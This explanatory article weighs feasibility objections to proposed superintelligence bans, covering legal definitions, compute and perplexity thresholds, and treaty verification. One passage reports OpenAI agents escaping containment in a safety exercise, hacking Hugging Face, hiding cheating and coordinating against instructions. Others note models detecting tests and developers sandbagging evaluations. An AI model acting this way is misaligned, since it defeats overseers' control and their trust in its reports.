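# Feasibility objections to superintelligence bans and advocates' replies

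## What a superintelligence ban would prohibit, and what it means to call one infeasible

A superintelligence ban is a legal prohibition on developing artificial intelligence that substantially exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It could be a national law or a treaty, and it could be permanent or last until a stated condition is met. No country has enacted one. Since October 2025, campaigners, researchers and legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed several versions, mostly because they fear that people could not control such a system. Many critics argue that a ban would not work, without disputing that fear. They say that nobody could write it precisely enough, enforce it, persuade China to join, or get it through a legislature.

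Whether a ban is feasible is a separate question from whether superintelligence is dangerous enough to deserve one, and people who take the danger seriously still disagree about the remedy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, even one of several years, may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposed a permanent ban by one country alone. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the American bill's sponsors but declined to endorse the bill.

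### The basic terms

A *superintelligence*, or ASI, would far outperform the best humans across a broad range of fields. Chess programs have long been far stronger than any human player, but they aren't superintelligences because they can only play chess. A superintelligence would have to outdo the best chemists, programmers, negotiators and military planners as clearly as those programs outdo grandmasters. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less capable system, about as good as people across all cognitive domains. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect AGI to come first. They want to halt development before it does, because an AGI able to do AI research could speed up the development of superintelligence.

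A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023 but no longer is. A law aimed at "frontier models" therefore covers different systems from year to year, unless its drafters define the term by a fixed numerical threshold.

The number they usually use is *training compute*, the total count of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. One Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022 that serves as a common unit of capacity, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps half that in practice. At that lower rate, a single H100 would need about 250 years to train DeepSeek-R1, and a thousand of them would need about three months.

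*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in two years. A legal limit set between those figures would then no longer stop anyone from building it.

*Recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. For example, a model might find a cheaper training method, which its developers use to train a successor that finds the next improvement sooner. Parts of this loop already exist. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that models at the AI company Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October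 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, the magazine Reason reported. A law against RSI would have to define how much of the work AI must do before the loop counts as recursive.

### The proposals

The Statement on Superintelligence is the broadest and least detailed of the proposals. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published it in October 2025. Tens of thousands of people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The Statement has no legal force and does not specify who would enforce the prohibition or how.

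A month later, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, tried to supply the missing rules and means of enforcement in a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above a set amount of compute, restricts research leading towards superintelligence, and tracks AI chips to check that members comply. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which the drafters think might take decades. No government has adopted the treaty. The drafters did not expect one to do so soon and offer it as an end goal, with a staged path for getting there.

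The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Britain on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group intends a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Under the draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops a superintelligent system in the United Kingdom could go to prison for life. The same maximum applies to automated AI research, roughly, research in which AI systems shape the aims or methods without a person approving them in advance. The law would not cover work done wholly abroad, so the draft obliges the home secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition and to convene, or help to convene, a ministerial meeting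 on the subject in each half of the year. The ban would last until Parliament repealed it, because the draft sets no date or test for lifting it.

Sobel's bill will probably not get that far because it is a private member's bill, which an individual legislator brings without the government. Such bills very rarely become law because parliamentary time is short, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. On the day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the government would not support it but was considering narrower measures against national security risks. By 15 September, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government replied that a ban is not the right approach, Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10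 says no* (2026).

The American counterpart is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled in full on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on advanced AI development. The pause would end once a federal regulator had established safety rules, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The ban extends beyond the usual meaning of superintelligence to systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, according to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the bill also covers a list of "precursor" traits. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also have to pursue international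 agreements that prevent anyone else from building superintelligence.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill, S. 5493, is now in the Senate and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, covered a Senate speech in early December in which Sanders again urged both the pause and the ban. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects him to try again in January, when the Democrats, with whom he sits, will have a Senate majority. That does not guarantee a majority for the ban. President Trump could also veto the bill, and in September he described AI as a race in which "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as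 quoted by Roll Call.

In early November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement. In a podcast interview he then proposed a "skinny bill", smaller than his September bill, that would stop recursive self-improvement from going ahead unchecked until people have better control of the situation. He thought it might win some Republican votes. According to Reason, when asked how the restriction would work, he pointed back to the September bill, so the proposal does not yet have its own mechanism. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a fuller measure on the same subject, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, described it as a ban on self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the work. It would also license frontier models and put independent auditors inside the companies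 that build them.

All of these except the Statement would apply well before a superintelligence exists. A law that banned only the finished system would apply too late to prevent it, so the drafters forbid earlier steps, such as large training runs or automated research. Much of the dispute over feasibility concerns those steps. Feasibility also depends on when the ban ends. A permanent ban is much harder to promise than one that ends when researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, though even that one has to hold for years or decades.

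### Five things "infeasible" can mean

A critic who calls a ban infeasible may be making any of five claims, and they call for different evidence.

Calling a ban infeasible may mean that nobody can define what it forbids, so developers and courts could not tell a legal system from an illegal one. Del Schlangen makes largely this argument in Reason. The ability to automate research is one of the traits that the American bill's sponsors want to outlaw, and they have said that today's models already have it. Schlangen concludes that the bill would prohibit AI that the leading companies are developing now.

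One objection is that even a perfectly clear ban may be impossible to verify, because a government or company could train a forbidden model in secret and inspectors would not find out in time. Assessing this objection mostly requires evidence about chips, electricity, buildings and informants rather than analysis of how the ban is drafted.

Or governments may refuse the limit. If leaders in Washington or Beijing believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, they may decline to sign however good the inspections are. Refusing to sign is a different problem from being unable to stop a known violator. Seismographs immediately detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but other countries failed to stop its weapons programme.

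Finally, "infeasible" often means only that legislatures will not pass a ban. The "long odds" of the Sanders-Casar bill refer to its chances of passing Congress, which have no bearing on whether the law would work.

It matters which claim of infeasibility is being made, because advocates often concede one while denying another. Scher and colleagues argue that their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states implemented it today, but they say in the same passage that the political will is missing. Objecting that no president would ever sign it repeats their concession. It is also a mistake to cite a favourable poll as evidence that inspectors could find a hidden data centre. An election can change a legislature within months, but detection gets harder the longer governments wait, because algorithmic progress steadily reduces the hardware a secret project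 would need.

They are still not fully independent. A state that cannot check on its rivals has a good reason to stay out of an agreement with them, so being unable to detect violations can also keep states from consenting. This is why the MIRI draft, written for governments that do not trust one another, gives so much space to verification.

### The charge that a ban would work and do harm

A different objection is that a ban would do harm even if it succeeded. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Some advocates acknowledge that a ban would have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues list those of their own treaty: the loss of useful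 AI that would otherwise be built, the loss of the American lead, some added risk of authoritarian abuse, possible leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses to industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think the race to superintelligence is worse.

That argument is about whether a ban is worth having, and it conflicts with the claim that a ban would have no effect, since a law nobody obeyed would not prevent any medical research. A critic can consistently hold both views only if they think a ban would stop some developers but not others, so that the public would lose the benefits of the lawful work and still face the danger from the rest. Several of the more serious objections take this form, and they depend on how many developers would escape the ban and what those developers could do.

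### Three questions for every objection

Three questions help sort the objections. Is the objection's premise true? If so, does it defeat the ban or only show that the ban would be imperfect? Does the objection count equally against the critic's alternative?

One objection is that a ban would catch most violators but not all of them. This is almost certainly true, since no law catches everybody. But the objection succeeds only if a developer who evaded enforcement would have enough chips, skilled staff and time to build a superintelligence, which is an open empirical question.

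Many advocates believe that a single uncontrolled superintelligence is enough for catastrophe. If so, the objection that some developers will evade a ban does not settle the matter without an estimate of how far behind they would be. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers would each reach superintelligence in three years without a ban. The ban stops nine, and the tenth, working in secret with a fraction of the hardware, takes twelve years. The ban then fails in the twelfth year, but it has delayed superintelligence by nine years. That may be most of what the drafters wanted from a treaty meant to give safety researchers time, but a permanent ban would still have failed. If the secret developer needs only four years, the ban gains one year and gives the lead to whoever was most willing to break the law, which makes the objection close to fatal.

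Many critics would rather license frontier models and audit the companies that make them. The objection that developers would hide from a ban also applies to licensing, since a developer willing to hide is unlikely to apply for a licence or admit an auditor. It applies with less force, however, because licensing lets companies keep building and selling, so fewer of them have a reason to hide. Preparing defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks or engineered diseases avoids the objection more fully because it doesn't depend on developers' compliance, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

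## Defining superintelligence in law before anyone has built it

People must be able to tell what a criminal law forbids before they act. Critics argue that a superintelligence ban cannot meet this requirement because developers learn what a system can do only after training it, and even then their tests can understate its abilities. Developers can measure some things beforehand, such as training compute, but critics say these are only proxies for capability. If the critics are right, legislators can either ban superintelligence itself and leave developers guessing which systems are illegal, or ban something measurable and sometimes prohibit the wrong systems.

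### How far the premises hold

The first premise is ordinary legal doctrine. American courts strike down criminal statutes so vague that people cannot tell what they prohibit, but they don't require an exact boundary. Nobody can say exactly what speed becomes reckless on a wet road, and careful drivers don't need to know, because driving slowly is clearly legal. A somewhat vague ban on superintelligence would likewise be tolerable if it left developers plenty of clearly legal work. It would be much harder to defend if it also covered the products they already sell.

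The second premise is mostly right. Developers cannot work out a model's abilities from its design. They can forecast its average error at predicting text. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes such a forecast, made from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But this kind of forecast doesn't show whether the finished model could design a pathogen. Still, a new ability rarely comes as a complete surprise, because developers test partly trained versions and know what the previous model could do.

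Discovering a model's forbidden abilities only after it is built is a bigger problem for a ban on development than for a ban on sale. A company can comply with a ban on sale by testing the finished model and deciding not to sell it, but if developing the model was itself a crime, the company has already committed it by the time it runs the test. A statute could avoid this by requiring developers to stop and report when a forbidden ability appears, and by punishing only those who continue.

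The third premise is true, but tests err mainly by missing capabilities that a model has. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes an exercise in which investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, posed as would-be attackers. They got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. That result shows that the models could do it. If the investigators had failed, a more skilled team might still have succeeded the following week, perhaps with better instructions or extra software tools. Models also increasingly show signs of detecting when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in use. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic's warning to investors, in its stock-market filing, that it "may deploy models whose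 behavior we cannot adequately verify". A regulator who knows the model less well than its developer will probably not do better.

Laws often use something measurable as a stand-in for what they are meant to prevent. Legislators want to keep impaired drivers off the road, so they forbid driving above a certain blood alcohol level, which police can measure. Some people drive badly below the limit and a few drive adequately above it, but the relation between alcohol and impairment is stable. The relation between training compute and capability is less so, because algorithmic progress keeps changing it. A compute limit used as a stand-in for superintelligence would therefore need regular revision, but it could still be useful.

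### What the Sanders-Casar bill forbids

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act draws three lines, the first of which is its definition of superintelligence. The wording of that definition has changed. The summary that Sanders and Casar released in early September covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, along with systems that someone could easily modify to do so. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill itself covers any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

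The change from "match or exceed" to "beat" matters because most researchers call a system that only matches people AGI. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, a July 2025 Senate bill on AI and national defence defines AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar's early summary used nearly the same words for superintelligence as this bill used for something weaker. A loose definition does little damage in the defence bill, which would have a committee study the subject, but it does more in a bill that could send people to prison for 20 years.

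"Most domains or tasks" is also hard to apply. Suppose a court had a list of 100 mental tasks and a model beat people at 60 of them, which would make it illegal. If the defence persuaded the court to add 30 tasks at which the model did worse than people, the model would beat people at 60 of 130 tasks, or 46 per cent, and would be legal. The outcome would also depend on whether "human" meant an average person or the best specialist in each field.

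The second line is a compute threshold. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, reports that the temporary pause applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

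The third line has drawn the most criticism. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it names six such traits, according to Reason. It prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one, and the ban covers use inside the company that built it. The first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The list also includes the ability to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

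A very wide range of abilities "could lead to" superintelligence, including better programming, longer memory, skill at designing chips and many of the abilities that make AI useful in a hospital. The phrase would do little harm if courts treated the six traits as the complete list, but if they treated them as examples, a developer could not know what else was illegal.

Read literally, the listed traits also cover systems that are not on the way to superintelligence. A poker program that bluffs can deceive humans, and a film-recommendation service that retrains itself on each day's viewing modifies its own functions. Regulators could write rules that exclude such cases, but a statute with long prison terms ought not to depend on their doing so.

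The first trait is a capacity, so a model that could automate AI research would be illegal even if its owner used it only to answer customers' emails. The British draft addresses the same worry by forbidding an activity, automated research that no person has approved in advance. A laboratory can usually tell whether its staff approved an experiment before it ran, which is much easier than listing everything its model could do in someone else's hands.

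Reason points out that the American bill's criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American law usually calls people reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. A company that knew its next model might gain a precursor trait, and trained it regardless, could face prosecution even if it had hoped for a different result. A company whose current model already speeds up its research would be in that position with almost every new training run. But there is a good reason to include recklessness. If prosecutors had to prove intent, developers could say that the forbidden ability had arrived unexpectedly, and sometimes that would be true.

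### Whether the bill outlaws models already in use

The best outside evidence on the first trait comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR examined internal company data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and test of success. AI tends to do best on these, so the speed-up across everything a frontier company does could be smaller.

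Schlangen concedes in Reason that it is debatable whether a doubling "greatly" accelerates research. But "greatly" qualifies only "accelerate", so the bill outlaws a system that can "automate" the research at any speed. A defence lawyer would reply that automating "the process" means doing all of it, from choosing the question to interpreting the results, and that people still do part of this work. The sponsors made that narrow reading harder to defend when they said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. By the sponsors' account, then, existing models have at least two of the listed traits.

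The case for a third, deceiving humans, is also strong. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors' September announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assigned task. They also tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

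The bill's coverage of current systems seems at least partly deliberate, since the sponsors present these abilities as the reason for acting now. Stan quotes Sanders comparing AI development to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough and "you hit the brakes". Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, have endorsed the bill, although the statements Cappelletti quotes from them concern the danger of superintelligence, not the drafting. However, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call.

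The bill's temporary pause on the next generation of models is hard to reconcile with a permanent ban that could outlaw the present one. After the pause, the new department is supposed to approve advanced systems. But if any model able to automate AI research stays illegal, the department would have little to approve at today's frontier. It would have to interpret the traits narrowly or grant charters only to systems weaker than those now on sale.

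Schlangen's objection therefore succeeds against the bill as written, but it doesn't show that every definition must fail. Drafters could, for example, limit the first trait to systems that carry out the whole research cycle without human direction, though this would move the legal threshold closer to the superintelligence they fear. A precursor rule will always catch some systems that are not superintelligent, and in 2026 those systems are commercial products with very many users.

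Anthropic faces a version of the same problem in its own safety policy, which has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed in current models. So a developer can apply a line of this kind in advance, although it is easier to do so candidly when the company wrote the rule and crossing it carries no risk of prison.

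### Naming harms instead of defining superintelligence

Campaigners often define what they want to ban by its result, such as any system that could cause human extinction. The second half of the Sanders-Casar definition takes this form. To a lawyer this is a poor basis for an offence, because a developer cannot check a design against it and a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could have disempowered humanity, which only the catastrophe itself would prove conclusively. Lawyers would rather use an operational proxy, a feature that people can observe beforehand and that tends to accompany the bad result.

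Congress took that approach to guns in 1994, when it banned semi-automatic "assault weapons". The law named some makes and models and identified others by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed enough of these features to comply and kept selling very similar rifles. AI developers would try the same, but most of the Sanders-Casar traits are more closely tied to the danger than a bayonet mount is. A company that really removed its model's ability to help design biological weapons would have made the model safer, as the law intended.

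Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, called the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement vague. He said it lacked a workable definition of superintelligence and argued that nobody could turn it into policy. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, answered him that November in a debate on the podcast Doom Debates. Tegmark argued that a law does not have to define superintelligence. He said it can set safety standards that name the harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and require companies to show that their systems will not cause them. Drug companies already have to show regulators that a medicine is safe before they sell it, without anyone having to define "dangerous chemical" in general.

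The Future of Life Institute has since drafted a law along these lines, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026. The act names cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the evasion of human control. It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems concerned, and it would ban the most dangerous ones outright.

Tegmark's reply largely answers Ball's objection about the definition, since "helps to make a biological weapon" is much clearer than "superintelligence". But a company would have to show that its model *cannot* do something, which tests are bad at showing. Advocates can accept this, because under a drug-style rule a company that cannot prove safety does not get approval. A superintelligence that nobody could prove safe would therefore stay off the market, even if the statute never mentioned superintelligence. A sceptic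 may fairly answer that if no company could ever meet the standard, the rule amounts to a ban, and the dispute is now about how to define adequate proof instead of superintelligence.

Timing is the other weakness. Medicines do nothing until someone takes them, so testing before sale is early enough. But many advocates of a ban fear that a superintelligence could escape control during training or testing. Standards meant to prevent this would have to apply before training, when there is no finished system to examine.

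Several bills would let a regulator decide where to draw the line. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three in Congress that would create a new body in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. One of these, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which they say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. An earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would start with research. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Energy Department would test for dangers such as loss of control and scheming, assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and send Congress a detailed recommendation for oversight within 360 days.

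Licensing has a definitional problem too, because a statute must specify which models need a licence. But mistakes do less harm under licensing, because an overbroad rule subjects the developer of a harmless model to paperwork and delay, whereas an overbroad ban prohibits the model.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold gives developers the most advance notice. They budget for a training run before they start it, so they know whether it will pass 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand H100 chips working at half their peak rate would reach that total in about 23 days. The European Union's AI Act already uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, though crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban.

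A limit on training compute doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest models of early 2025, but its training compute was less than half the American bill's limit, so the pause would not have applied to it. A very large model trained only to forecast the weather could exceed the limit without posing a comparable danger. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to work on each answer, and neither adds to its training compute.

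A capability threshold restricts what a system can do, which is the right target for a ban. In its most precise form, it is a set score on a specified test, such as completing half of a collection of week-long research projects without help. This is much clearer than "greatly accelerate", and the score keeps its meaning when training methods improve. But the developer learns the score only after training. Ordinary benchmarks are also designed for companies that are trying to do well, while a legal limit gives developers a strong reason to want a low score. Testers would therefore have to work hard to bring out abilities that the developer would rather not find.

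A regulator might combine the two, using compute to decide which models to examine and tests to decide which of those to forbid. The Sanders-Casar bill contains both kinds of criterion but doesn't connect them this way. Under the bill, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations would fall outside the pause but could still be permanently illegal for having a precursor trait.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

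OpenAI's leaders have suggested a measure somewhere between the two. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the *n* words that actually came next were given probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives the words of a four-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and its reciprocal, 4, is the perplexity. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.

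On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal is not a ban, but a ban could use the same measure by forbidding any model whose perplexity on a chosen text fell below a certain value.

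Perplexity has two advantages. Developers can forecast it before a large training run, as OpenAI did with the closely related error figure for GPT-4, so they would have some warning. It also reflects improvements in training methods. If a company got a stronger model from the same compute, it would still be under a compute threshold, but the model's perplexity would fall closer to the limit.

It is much less clear what perplexity value would correspond to superintelligence. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues showed in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of that time predicted text better than people, though they were far from superhuman at almost everything else. A law therefore could not simply set a perplexity limit at the human level. Someone would have to work out from earlier models which values go with which dangerous abilities.

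Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan is not opposed to such measurements, and was lead author on the 2020 research showing that prediction error falls in a regular way as compute grows.

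The point about reinforcement learning is the most damaging. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks such as fixing a program and receives a reward when it succeeds. It can become much better at the tasks without becoming any better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to its perplexity limit could therefore put its effort into reinforcement learning and build a more capable agent with the same score. The limit would also be easy to game, because a developer would want its model to look worse than it is, and making a model predict badly takes no skill. For example, the developer could raise the model's perplexity by slightly blurring its probabilities before the test.

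### What an outside inspector could check

The measures differ in what an inspector would need to see.

| Where the law draws the line | Can developers know beforehand? | What an inspector would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Records of chips and their use | Says little about what the model can do |
| Score on a capability test | Only roughly | The finished model, with its safeguards off, and skilled testers | A low score may mean a poor test or a model that held back |
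| Listed traits | Only roughly | The same, plus an agreed test for each trait | Words such as "deceive" cover ordinary software |
| Perplexity | Fairly well | The unaltered model and a text kept secret from the developer | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |

Training compute is the easiest to check, at least when the inspector knows where the data centre is, because it leaves physical traces in chips and electricity use. Perplexity is the next easiest, since an inspector who could run the original model, rather than a version prepared for the visit, would need only a suitable text and a standard calculation. Capability tests are practical but cost more and leave more room for argument. No inspector could check whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence, because that is a prediction about future research rather than a property of the model.

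For research automation, the inspector would also have to examine the company's internal records. METR could assess Anthropic because the company gave it access to them, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could accelerate other developers. An inspector enforcing a ban would need a legal right to such records, and a court would need a way to examine them without making them public.

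## Detecting a secret project

Those checks work only if inspectors know which building to visit, and a developer who means to break a ban will not tell them. Critics argue that nobody else could find it, because AI is software and a trained model is a file that can fit on a portable drive and be copied in minutes. Inspectors looking for a secret nuclear programme can test dust for traces of uranium, but a secret model leaves no similar physical trace. On this view, governments would have to take one another's word that they were complying.

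Advocates reply that inspectors should look for the training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and people with the rare skills to use them. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, as much as several thousand American homes, and nearly all of that power becomes heat that cooling systems have to remove.

Objectors are right that a finished model or a small experiment leaves almost nothing to find, and advocates are right that a very large data centre is hard to hide. They mainly disagree about sites of intermediate size, which might be small enough to hide and still large enough to matter.

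### The checks in the MIRI treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty focuses on chips and people. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are legal but monitored. The developer must submit the code, the data and a compute estimate beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models, because people have already downloaded many of them and the copies cannot be recalled.

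Nobody can measure from outside a building how many FLOP the computers inside perform, so the treaty also controls the chips. Any group of connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be kept at a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Members would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster, using compulsory declarations, sales records, electricity data and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Owners would keep their chips, but someone with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely.

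Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. The small number of companies involved makes this easier. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Production would stop at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. The drafters acknowledge that China's own growing chip industry would need the same monitoring.

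At a declared site, inspectors would have to tell legal work from illegal work. Companies could keep running existing models for customers, so busy chips alone would not prove a violation. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If these checks did not rule out illegal training, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

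None of this would stop someone from inventing a cheaper training method, so the treaty also restricts research. Inspectors would interview AI researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in the organisations most likely to break the rules. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and no confidentiality agreement could stop an employee from reporting a violation.

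A member that suspects a hidden site can ask for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to an undeclared place. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. But the treaty's Executive Council must first agree by consensus, and its only members at the start are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model, gives the host no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no state has ever demanded one. A veto would leave the site unsearched, but it would certainly raise suspicion, and the draft lets both governments keep watching each other by satellite and other means.

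### Small clusters are slow and large ones are fast

The limit of 16 chips follows from arithmetic. If each H100 works at half its peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the time a cluster needs is

time in seconds = training compute ÷ (number of chips × 0.5 × 10¹⁵).

Sixteen chips perform 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years. The table gives the same calculation for larger clusters. Its costs are scaled up from the drafters' 2025 price for 16 chips and exclude the building and power supply. The last column shows when the drafters would expect to have registered clusters of each size.

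| H100-equivalents | Cost of the chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | $3 million | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3.3 minutes | 5.6 hours | Day 1 |

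Scher and colleagues estimate times about half as long because they assume a less precise number format, in which the chip runs twice as fast. On their figures, 16 chips would still need two years to reach the prohibited level. Someone could do that in a spare room, but leading companies had already passed that model size in 2024.

The registration targets are the nearest thing to a published estimate of how soon a covert project would be discovered. For most cluster sizes, the target falls close to the day a cluster could finish an illegal run begun on the treaty's first day. For example, a 1,000-chip cluster would need 12 days by the drafters' figures, and they want it registered by day 10. However, these targets are for governments that cooperate, so they are of little use for estimating how soon a cluster would be found if a government were hiding it. They are also hard to reconcile with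 the treaty's own deadline of 120 days for every cluster, since the drafters do not expect the smallest ones to be registered until the second year.

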